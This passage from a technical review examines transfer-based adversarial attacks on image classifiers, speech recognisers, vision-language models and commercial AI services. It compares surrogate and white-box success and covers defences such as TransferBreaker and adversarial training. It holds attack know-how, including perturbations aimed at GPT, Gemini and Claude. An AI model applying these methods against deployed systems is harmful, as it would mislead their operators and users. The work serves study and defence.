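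Shared weights can therefore pass on weaknesses that shared data would not. Nakkiran's "bugs" fooled one network but not others trained on the same images, and a victim fine-tuned from that network would probably inherit some of them. In the Gaussian example with two separate signals, a victim trained independently might use the other half of the measurements, but a fine-tuned one would start out using the surrogate's half, and fine-tuning would probably do little to change that.

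An experiment could separate the two links by attacking three victims from the same surrogate:

- a victim fine-tuned from the surrogate's own base model
- a victim fine-tuned from another base model, trained separately on the same data
- a victim fine-tuned from a base model trained on different data

A drop in attack success from the first victim to the second would measure how much shared weights add, and a further drop for the third would measure how much shared data adds. Training a second large base model is expensive, so the available experiments only approximate this design.

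### Experiments that partly separate weights from data

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, varied the starting weights of digit classifiers. They trained the surrogate on MNIST and the victim on 74 images from USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. They then attacked images the victim had classified correctly, using FGSM with a budget equivalent to about 16/255. A victim that started from random weights misclassified fewer than 20% of the adversarial examples. The rate was 29% when the surrogate and the victim had both started from a third network, trained on house numbers, and 82% when the victim had started from the surrogate itself.

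That last attack caused more errors than white-box FGSM did, which suggests that FGSM, a single-step attack, was weak. The comparison also does not separate the two links, because a victim fine-tuned from the surrogate had inherited its weights and had also learned indirectly from 60,000 MNIST images. In another digit task, however, the attack came closer to white-box strength when the models were trained independently than when they shared a starting point.

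Speech recognition offers a closer approximation. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, attacked versions of wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns first from unlabelled recordings (pre-training) and then from transcribed speech. They tried to make the victim output a chosen sentence. The table shows the character-level success rate for surrogates that all came from one small pre-trained model. Two unrelated sentences score about 15–20% on this measure, so anything lower is a failure.

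| Transcribed speech used to fine-tune the surrogate | Two victims with the same pre-trained weights | Larger victim, pre-trained separately on the same recordings | Two victims without pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 hours | 43%, 69% | 45% | 8%, 8% |
| 10 hours | 64%, 81% | 13% | 4%, 5% |
| 1 hour | 53%, 73% | 8% | 4%, 3% |

With little transcribed speech, the surrogate worked only on victims that shared its pre-trained weights. With 960 hours, it did about as well on the separately pre-trained victim as on one of the two that shared its weights. The separately pre-trained victim was also larger, so weights were not the only difference.

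Shared weights are not necessary for transfer. Olivier and colleagues also compared wav2vec 2.0 with HuBERT, a model with nearly the same architecture but a different pre-training method. The large versions of the two models were pre-trained separately on the same 60,000 hours of recordings. The attack success rate was 49% from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT and 72% in the other direction, compared with about 97% for white-box attacks. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) also found transfer both ways, but there wav2vec 2.0 was the better surrogate, so which model is the better surrogate seems to depend on the attack.

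Without pre-training, however, sharing training data did not make attacks transfer well. When two recognisers were trained from random weights on the same 960 transcribed hours, attacks built on one succeeded against the other at rates of only 19% and 23%, barely above chance. Olivier and colleagues suggest that transcription requires only some of the features in speech, so two recognisers can learn different ones. In pre-training, a model has to predict hidden parts of the recording itself, which should lead models to learn a fuller and more similar set of features. They did not test this directly. Abdullah et al. (2022) identified six other factors that affect such attacks on speech recognisers, including the type of network and the size of the vocabulary, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*.

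### Image classifiers built on public backbones

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones, which are pre-trained networks that supply the features for a classifier. They compared about 20,000 surrogate–victim pairs. Their simplest attack needs only the backbone φ. It uses PGD to change the image x into an x′ that maximises

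1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

so that the features of the changed image point in a different direction from the original ones. If the victim's owner trained only new final layers, φ is exactly the same inside the victim, and the attack distorts the features on which the victim's answer depends.

This backbone attack came close to white-box success on average, and it beat almost all attacks computed on other classifiers fine-tuned from the same backbone. Attacks computed on those classifiers also worked well when the victim's owner had trained only the final layers, but much less well when the owner had trained all the weights.

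A likely reason is that two separately fine-tuned models both move away from the base model. If their changes are equally long and perpendicular, the models are √2, or about 1.4, times as far from each other as each is from the base. The digit experiment fits this explanation, because the victim's starting model was a much better surrogate than another model trained from it. But the backbone attack also used a different loss, which may account for part of its advantage.

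Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that having the backbone's weights is about as useful as knowing every detail of the victim's training without having the weights. Their experiment doesn't quite test this, because the surrogates used to represent full knowledge of the training were fine-tuned from the same backbone as the victims, with a different batch size, so they also benefited from the shared starting weights.

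### Speech recognisers in three languages

In *TransferBreaker*, the broadest recent test of attacks from a base model, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four public speech recognisers once each in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, which gave 12 victims. Each fine-tuning used about 30 hours of speech. They computed adversarial examples on the base models with a 50-step version of PGD. The perturbation was at least 27 decibels below the signal, or at most about 1/500 of the speech's energy, so a listener might notice a faint hiss in the pauses.

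The table gives the word error rate, averaged over the three languages. This is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken, so it can exceed 100%.

| Base model | Fine-tuned victim, no attack | Fine-tuned victim, attack computed on the base model | Base model under the same attack (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 15.6 | 93.4 | 143.4 |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 15.7 | 83.4 | 148.3 |
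| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 18.3 | 100.4 | 114.7 |
| MMS-1B | 15.9 | 93.1 | 137.4 |
| Average | 16.4 | 92.6 | 136.0 |

Nafez and colleagues describe the transferred attacks as nearly as strong as white-box ones. They may be right, but the study reports no white-box attack on an undefended fine-tuned victim, so how the two compare on such a victim is unknown. The white-box figures in the table are for the base models. The ratio 92.6/136.0, or 0.68, measures how much of the effect remains when the attack is transferred from the base model to the victim. The base models' lower accuracy in these languages also affects the ratio, since their average error rate was 24.5 even without an attack.

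The difference between 93 and 136 also exaggerates the practical gap, because a transcript with an error rate of 93 is already useless. Much of Whisper's excess comes from added words. Under attack, it can produce fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching.

More fine-tuning did little to protect the victims. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech and tested them along the way. Accuracy on ordinary recordings improved steadily, but between 30 and 1,000 hours the error rate under attack fell by only 4 to 5 points and remained at about 82%. In terms of the earlier calculation, even 1,000 hours of training did not move the victims far enough from the base model to break the alignment.

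### A defence against the known surrogate

Unlike most defenders, the owner of a fine-tuned model knows which surrogate an attacker will probably use, namely the public base model. Ordinary adversarial training is meant to shrink the victim's gradient g in every direction, which lowers ‖g‖₂ in the earlier formula for the loss increase, εR‖g‖₂. An owner worried only about attacks from the base model can instead reduce R by training the victim to resist perturbations along the base model's gradient.

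TransferBreaker, the defence proposed by Nafez and colleagues, starts from this idea. It fine-tunes the victim on ordinary recordings and on two kinds of adversarial examples, some computed on the base model alone and others on a mixture of the base model's and the victim's gradients. With h_b and h_t for the internal representations of the base model and the victim, and d for the number of values in each, it also adds the penalty

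(1/d) ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖₂²

This keeps the victim's representation of an attacked recording close to the base model's representation of the original.

TransferBreaker reduced the average error rate under attacks built on the base model from 92.6 to 27.8, but raised it on ordinary recordings from 16.4 to 18.9. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning did worse on both, with error rates of 42.8 under attack and 20.3 on ordinary recordings. However, an attacker who knows the defence can apply it to a surrogate too. Against such attackers, the average error rate in Polish and Portuguese was 43.1 with TransferBreaker and 45.0 with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, so most of TransferBreaker's advantage disappeared.

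### A surrogate trained on the victim's own data

The study tests the shared-data claim most directly by comparing attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Nafez and colleagues trained the victims with TransferBreaker, so the results apply to models built to resist transfer. The surrogates had the same starting weights and defence as the victims. The researchers trained one surrogate on audiobook recordings instead of the volunteers' recordings used for the victim. They trained another on the victim's own training data, so it differed only in its random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. The table gives word error rates.

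| Source of the perturbation | Polish, Whisper-medium | Polish, wav2vec 2.0 | Portuguese, Whisper-medium | Portuguese, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Base model | 24.2 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 32.7 |
| Surrogate trained on other data | 44.1 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Surrogate trained on the victim's data, different seed | 48.6 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| The victim itself (white-box) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 61.0 |
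| For reference: white-box attack on a victim with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | 57.0 | 54.1 | 57.8 | 61.6 |

Attacks built on the same-data surrogate added 75% to 80% as many errors as the white-box attack, not counting those the victim made without an attack. The surrogate trained on other data added 63% to 71% as many, and the base model only 15% to 27%. Training the surrogate on the victim's data raised the error rate by about 4.5 points in every column, much less than the 16 to 23 points gained by replacing the base model with a surrogate that had the same defence. Both surrogates also shared the victim's starting weights, so the test doesn't measure how well shared data would work alone.

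Nafez and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of about 8 to 9 points between surrogate and white-box attacks to differences between training runs. Even when the data, architecture and starting weights are the same, two runs with different seeds follow different paths and end up with partly different weaknesses.

The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the two models' gradient alignment or repeat the experiment with several seeds. Part of the gap may also come from the attack. When they combined six checkpoints from the other-data surrogate's training, its attacks raised the Polish victims' error rate by about 2 more points. A similar gain for the same-data surrogate would close roughly a quarter of the gap. The gap might be even smaller for an undefended victim, since the base model alone can ruin its transcripts.

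### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

Shared starting weights matter even more if the attacker perturbs a model's internal representation directly instead of its input. The two networks that Gupta and colleagues analysed, with identical outputs but different representations, show how much such an attack can lose. Suppose the first network's output is w·φ(x), and the second uses the same representation rotated by a matrix Q, with its final weights adjusted to match. The most damaging ℓ2 perturbation for the first network points along w. If the attacker adds the same perturbation to the second network's representation, the ratio of the second effect to the first is

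w·(Qw) / ‖w‖₂²

This is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the cosine has a typical size of 1/√H, the same as for any two random directions. When H is 512, that is 0.044. The perturbation is as likely to lower the second network's loss as to raise it.

Fine-tuning from a common base largely avoids this problem. Gupta and colleagues compared 13 versions of a Llama 3 language model from three fine-tuning runs. For the same text, the average cosine between the internal representations of any two versions was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for separately developed models with representations of the same size. Some of those separately developed pairs still scored as high as 0.99 on a similarity measure that ignores rotations. Such models may organise text in much the same way but in different coordinates, whereas models fine-tuned from one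 base mostly keep the same coordinates. An attack on the input does not require matching coordinates, because each model computes its own representation of the changed input.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images or describes them. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into features, an adapter converts the features into a form a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Developers can reuse a public encoder, so two models may have the same encoder but different adapters and language models.

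Perturbations seem to transfer better when the encoders are similar. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) reports that attacks aiming for a chosen output transferred notably better between models with similar encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and that results varied drastically between other models. In *VEAttack* (2025), perturbations computed on the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL had little success in disrupting the captions of other models. *VEAttack* suggests that the encoders' features differ too much for a perturbation designed for one to work on another. Two-dimensional maps of the features showed large differences, but such maps are weak evidence about attack directions.

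Gupta and colleagues attribute poor transfer to the adapter. No two models they compared had similar image representations just after the adapter, and they argue that images therefore behave like perturbations to an internal representation. This doesn't follow from their theorem. The image is an input, and if two models gave the same answer to every image, an attack that changed the image would transfer perfectly however much their adapters differed. When an attack transfers poorly, the models must respond differently to changed images, and different adapters may be one cause.

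*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) explains this more directly by looking at which parts of an image matter to each model. One encoder spread its attention over several regions, while another concentrated on a few small patches, so a perturbation aimed at the first could miss the patches the second used. The important regions also differed between an encoder on its own and LLaVA, a complete vision-language model, as it wrote an answer. Access to the victim's encoder may help an attacker less than access to a classifier's backbone would, because the language model can rely on parts of the image that an encoder-only attack barely changed.

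## How perturbation size, attack goal and defences change the gap

A surrogate attack can come close to white-box success in one test and fall far short in another, even when the surrogate and the victim stay the same. The gap between surrogate and white-box success depends largely on how large a perturbation the test allows and whether any wrong answer counts as a success. Defending the victim can change the gap even more.

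### How a large budget hides the gap

Against an undefended image classifier, the white-box success rate rises steeply with the perturbation budget ε and levels off near 100% at a small budget. The surrogate success rate rises more slowly, since an attack with gradient alignment R needs roughly 1/R times the budget to reach the same boundary, but it also nears 100% at a larger budget. The gap is almost zero in tests beyond that larger budget and can be large in tests below it.

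Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, measured three points on this curve. They computed adversarial examples on an undefended WideResNet-50-2 and tested them on two versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. The table gives success rates on ImageNet under three ℓ∞ budgets. The first three methods refine iterative FGSM, and LGV is the ensemble method described earlier.

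| Attack | Ordinary victim, 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Adversarially trained victim, 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-FGSM | 43.6% | 66.4% | 83.5% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 15.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.8% | 77.3% | 88.8% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| VNI-FGSM | 68.0% | 90.1% | 96.9% | 1.9% | 4.1% | 13.2% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 15.2% |

A white-box attack on the ordinary ResNet-50 would probably succeed almost every time, even at 4/255, so the figures for that victim roughly equal relative success in per cent. For MI-FGSM, the gap shrinks from about 42 percentage points at 4/255 to 11 at 16/255. The differences between attacks also shrink, with LGV's lead over TI-FGSM falling from 47 points at the smallest budget to 16 at the largest. A benchmark that used only 16/255, the common setting, would make all four attacks look fairly close to white-box success.

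Suya and colleagues also found that, with a large enough budget, nearly all the attacks they tried approached 100% success against undefended models. But success could fall below 60% when they halved the budget to 8/255.

Fooling a model on the last few inputs can take a very large perturbation. Liu and colleagues moved images along VGG-16's gradient until both VGG-16 and ResNet-152 misclassified them. To succeed on every image, they needed root-mean-square changes of up to 81 on the 0–255 pixel scale, which would be obvious to anyone.

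The perturbation budgets used in experiments also affect how well the results support explanations of transfer. Djilani and colleagues list ten explanations, including gradient similarity and shared non-robust features, and object that the supporting experiments mostly used large budgets and weak or undefended victims. Half of the experiments they list had no defended victim. Their comparison of budgets is rough, because the experiments used different norms and datasets, but the objection seems fair. An explanation that fits results at 16/255 may explain little of a surrogate's success at 4/255.

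### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of the correct class. On ImageNet, that leaves 999 acceptable wrong answers. If z_k is the victim's score for class k and y is the correct class, the attack succeeds when

z_k > z_y for at least one k ≠ y

A targeted attack towards class t succeeds only when

z_t > z_k for every k ≠ t

The two models therefore have to agree on both where the correct class ends and which class lies beyond that boundary. The perturbation also must not raise a third class's score above the target class's.

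The class an attacker chooses is usually further away than the nearest wrong one, which hurts the surrogate attack more than the white-box attack. In the earlier example, with ε = 8 and R = 0.25, the white-box attack can reach boundaries up to 8 away and the surrogate attack up to 2 away. If the nearest wrong class is 1 away and the chosen class is 4 away, the white-box attack can reach either, but the surrogate attack can reach only the nearest.

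Liu and colleagues found that most of their untargeted examples transferred between networks, but targeted ones rarely did. When they aimed for a chosen class with perturbations of about the same size, every example produced that class in the network used to compute it, but at most 4% did so in another network. Larger perturbations narrowed the gap for untargeted attacks but not for targeted ones.

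Their maps of the classifiers' answers suggest why. They varied a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it. The boundaries around the correct answer nearly coincided across all five networks. Close to the photograph, three ResNets made the same first mistake along the gradient, calling the fish an orange. Further out, the networks gave different wrong answers, and no network's map contained more than 21 of the 1,000 possible answers. An attacker who only follows the gradient in a straight line will therefore seldom reach a particular class.

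Attacking several surrogates at once improved transfer. Liu and colleagues crafted adversarial images against four networks and tested them on a fifth. When the attack aimed for a chosen class, the fifth network predicted that class for 11% to 46% of the images. Untargeted attacks fooled it 94% to 100% of the time, with smaller perturbations.

Attacks have improved since, but for most the difference remains large. Wang and colleagues tested five methods with both goals in their February 2026 benchmark, using a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The table averages their results over seven undefended victims. The last column gives targeted success on the surrogate itself, a rough guide to what a white-box attack can achieve.

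| Method | Any wrong answer | The chosen answer | The chosen answer, on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM | 79% | 15% | 99.9% |
| DeCoWA | 82% | 26% | 100% |
| BSR | 84% | 27% | 100% |
| OPS | 96% | 24% | 84.4% |
| L2T | 85% | 78% | 100% |

If white-box targeted attacks on the victims also succeed nearly every time, STM's relative success is about 0.8 for untargeted attacks and 0.15 for targeted ones. OPS is the best method for untargeted attacks but one of the weaker ones for targeted attacks.

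L2T, which learns at each step which image transformations to combine, is a striking exception. If its result holds up, what lies beyond the decision boundaries of separately trained networks is much more similar than older attacks suggested. The result calls for some caution because Wang and colleagues name a different method, Everywhere, as the best targeted attack of this type, even though L2T has the higher success rate on every undefended victim model in their results.

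The comparison also favours targeted attacks because they ran for 300 steps and the untargeted ones for 10. On one victim, a transformer-like network named Visformer, targeted L2T produced the chosen class more often (93.6%) than untargeted L2T produced any error (88.0%).

Suya and colleagues raised the success rate of a targeted MIDI-FGSM attack on a DenseNet-201 from less than 20% to nearly 80% by running it for more steps. The attack fooled the surrogates almost immediately, so an attacker who stopped at that point would have missed most of the gain. More steps are not always better, though. In a test on an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten steps while the loss on the surrogates kept rising. A surrogate attacker without queries has to guess when to stop, whereas a white-box attacker can see when the attack has succeeded.

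*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* includes targeted attacks at 16/255 to check that its conclusions do not depend on the easier, untargeted goal. It also tests targeted attacks at 4/255, but describes that setting as overly strict.

### Defended victims

Adversarial training widens the gap far more than reducing the budget does. In the first table, changing the victim from an ordinary ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained one reduced LGV's success at 4/255 from 90.1% to 1.3%. White-box attacks also weaken, but much less. Djilani and colleagues compared white-box and surrogate attacks on nine defended ImageNet models, using AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, for the white-box rate. The table shows four of these models, with the best of ten attacks computed on a single undefended surrogate, all at 4/255.

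| Victim | White-box success | Best surrogate success | Relative success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 43.8% | 2.9% | 0.07 |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial training with heavy augmentation | 26.0% | 1.1% | 0.04 |
| Swin-L, adversarial training with heavy augmentation | 26.0% | 1.1% | 0.04 |
| Combination of a robust and an ordinary network | 25.5% | 2.7% | 0.10 |

Across all nine models, relative success was between 0.03 and 0.10. A larger budget did not close the gap. At 16/255, about 84% of the best surrogate attacks in the first table still failed against the ResNet-50, whereas a white-box attack at four times the smaller budget would probably succeed almost every time.

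Against these victims, an attacker without the parameters can do much better than these low rates by querying the victim instead of using another network's gradient. Square, an attack that uses no surrogate and makes up to 1,000 queries per image, fooled the defended ResNet-50 16% of the time and Swin-L 9% of the time.

Part of the problem was the choice of surrogate. Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with two versions of WideResNet-101-2, one ordinary and one strongly defended:

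- Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the ordinary surrogate was better by an average of 35 percentage points. With an attack called GHOST, it succeeded 49.4% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the defended surrogate.
- Against defended victims, the defended surrogate was better by an average of about 6 points. GHOST's success against Swin-L rose from 0.5% to 8.2%.

In the second result, relative success against Swin-L rises to about 0.3, so matching the victim's robustness closes part of the gap to white-box success but leaves most of it. Similarly, for the fine-tuned speech recognisers, copying the victim's defence made surrogate attacks much stronger, but still weaker than white-box attacks.

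LGV's success rate against an undefended victim varied little with the starting surrogate (87.4% and 81.3%). Djilani and colleagues suspected that LGV's extra training removes a surrogate's robustness, and their test confirmed it. AutoAttack always fooled all ten networks they collected from that training, whereas GHOST's altered copies of the same defended surrogate kept an average accuracy of 51.5% under attack.

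Djilani and colleagues attribute their results to correlation between models. They argue that ordinary adversarial training smooths the victim's loss, which disrupts attacks that rely on similar gradients. Heavy data augmentation and larger models go further and "decorrelate" the victim's gradients and boundaries from the surrogate's, and combining networks also shifts the boundaries. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they measured the cosine between input gradients and found that defended victims aligned better with defended surrogates than with ordinary ones, even across very different architectures.

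The measurement supports a link between alignment and transfer, but it does not show that augmentation caused the difference, because the heavily augmented models also had more pretraining and different architectures. Model size alone seems to have contributed little, since surrogate attacks did about as well on the larger versions of these models as on the smaller ones.

The combination of a robust and an ordinary network only partly fits the explanation. It had the lowest white-box success rate of the nine models, but at 4/255 most surrogate attacks succeeded against it two to four times as often as against Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suggest that its ordinary component shares weaknesses with ordinary surrogates. At 4/255, MI-FGSM also fooled the combination slightly more often than the adversarially trained ResNet-50 (2.0% and 1.7%). At 16/255, it fooled the combination less often (6.2%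 and 11.2%), so the ranking of defences can depend on the budget.

Defences that clean the image before classifying it look weaker against the newest attacks. Wang and colleagues report that OPS, computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, succeeded 98.1% of the time against a denoiser called HGD and 88.9% against DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations. Iterative FGSM, an older attack that overfits the surrogate, succeeded only 5.9% and 8.7% of the time. Testing these defences with the older attack alone would have greatly overestimated their robustness.

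Against the benchmark's adversarially trained victim, iterative FGSM has a success rate of 39.7% and several other weak attacks score almost the same, probably because the victim gets about 39% of the images wrong without any attack. If so, OPS's score of 60.9% means that it fooled the victim on only about 35% of the images the victim had originally classified correctly. Targeted success rates are less affected because an ordinary error seldom produces the chosen class. All the targeted attacks scored 0.3% or less against this victim except OPS, which scored 45.2%, oddly more than against any undefended victim.

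### Defences that only hide the gradient

Some defences have the opposite effect and make surrogate attacks look stronger than white-box ones, because they mask the victim's gradients. Suppose a model's owner multiplies all its class scores by 1,000 before converting them to probabilities. This doesn't change which score is highest, so every answer and decision boundary stays the same. But for most images, the probability of the predicted class now rounds to exactly 1. If the prediction is correct, the loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so FGSM adds ε · sign(0) = 0 and the white-box attack fails.

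Multiplying the victim's scores by 1,000 doesn't change the attacker's surrogate, so the surrogate's adversarial examples cross the victim's decision boundary as often as before. If they succeed 80% of the time and the white-box attack never does, relative success is infinite, even though the victim is as vulnerable as it was. A white-box attacker who notices the multiplication can divide the scores by 1,000 or compute the gradient from the scores instead of the probabilities.

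Defences can also hide gradients unintentionally. According to Djilani and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues saw this after adversarial training with small perturbations, and their substitute attack got around it when they doubled the budget. Training with larger perturbations made the model more robust.

The usual remedy is to try several kinds of white-box attack and count the strongest. AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients is less likely to defeat it. AutoAttack beat every surrogate attack by a wide margin on all nine defended models, so there is no sign that those defences merely hid their gradients.

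### The data behind pretrained surrogates

In many tests of surrogate attacks, the attacker benefits from the shared data on which the argument depends. The attacker usually downloads a pretrained ImageNet classifier and uses it to attack another ImageNet classifier. The attacker collects no data, but the surrogate was trained on essentially the same photographs as the victim. Suya and colleagues object that such tests give the attacker high-quality data without acknowledgement, so they classify these attacks by the data used to train the surrogate. Under that classification, the most studied kind of transfer attack is one by an attacker who can sample the victim's data distribution.

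LGV depends on this access even more directly, because it continues training the surrogate, presumably on ImageNet images. An attacker could not do this if the victim model were trained on a company's private photographs.

Suya and colleagues found no transfer attack designed for an attacker who has plenty of data but little or no overlap with the victim's data. One of their examples is an attacker who has ImageNet but wants to fool a medical image classifier. High success rates in ordinary benchmarks therefore support the shared-data argument only where its first condition already holds. They provide little evidence about how often a real attacker can meet that condition.

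Relative success against the defended ResNet-50 was only 0.07, even though it and the undefended surrogate were both trained on ImageNet. Adversarial training changed what the victim learned from the same original photographs.

Keeping the training data secret is not a reliable defence either. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* compared 60 detectors and found that attacks transferred better between those that shared a backbone, training data or pretraining data. The most important factor was an exact backbone match for one attack and shared training and pretraining data for another. Choosing the most effective surrogate for each victim also revealed weaknesses that closely matched pairs did not account for.

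### Commercial services

Commercial services are the most realistic victims, but they are the least useful for measuring how close a surrogate attack comes to white-box success, because an outsider cannot run a white-box attack on them. Outsiders also do not know the services' training data, so they cannot tell whether overlap with the surrogate's data helped. A high success rate still shows that the surrogate attack is dangerous.

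In an early test on Clarifai, an image-labelling service, Liu and colleagues also found that targeted examples caused errors much more often than they produced the chosen class. Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, and the researchers judged by eye whether the returned labels fitted the picture. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, 57% of the examples received irrelevant labels and 2% received labels close to the chosen class. With an ensemble of four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%.

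*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) extended such tests to Alibaba Cloud, Baidu Cloud, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud Vision, and varied how the attacker built the surrogate and the adversarial examples. It also describes a problem with scoring. These services return several labels, and a reasonable list may omit the expected label or rank it below another. For example, a service may recognise a baseball without ranking "baseball" first. A test that counts such lists as errors will report successful attacks on images that the service labelled correctly.

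One response is to report two scores. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested attacks on Baidu's service and reported how often the top label was wrong and how often the correct label was missing from the top five. Its method beat the alternatives by at least 5 percentage points on both scores, but the test used only 60 images, so 5 points is three images.

Tests by Zhang and colleagues on Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba showed that perturbation size also matters for these services. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them. A service receives whole-number pixel values, and rounding can alter a perturbation that worked inside the attacker's software.

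More recent tests target general-purpose models that accept images. *ADVEDM* (2025) used four public image encoders as surrogates to attack commercial models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, with 100 photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Success fell by about 20% for one of its two methods and 30% for the other, compared with grey-box tests, in which the attacker had partial knowledge of the victim. This is a moderate loss for an attacker who knew nothing about the commercial models' internals, but the loss relative to a white-box attack may be larger.

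*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) covers newer victim models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It compares its method, O-Attack, with two earlier ones. All three use the same surrogates, three public CLIP models trained to match images with captions, which makes it easier to attribute differences in success to the attack method.

Attacks do not always transfer well to commercial models, however. *JECA^2* (2026) attacked models that judge whether an image is fake and explain their answer. Examples computed on one such model, SIDA, succeeded 38.5% of the time against another, FakeShield, and using an ensemble of surrogates raised the success rate to 45.2%. Transfer to closed commercial services was limited, and the paper does not present those results as a strong practical attack. It attributes part of the difference to the services' unknown image encoders and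 preprocessing.
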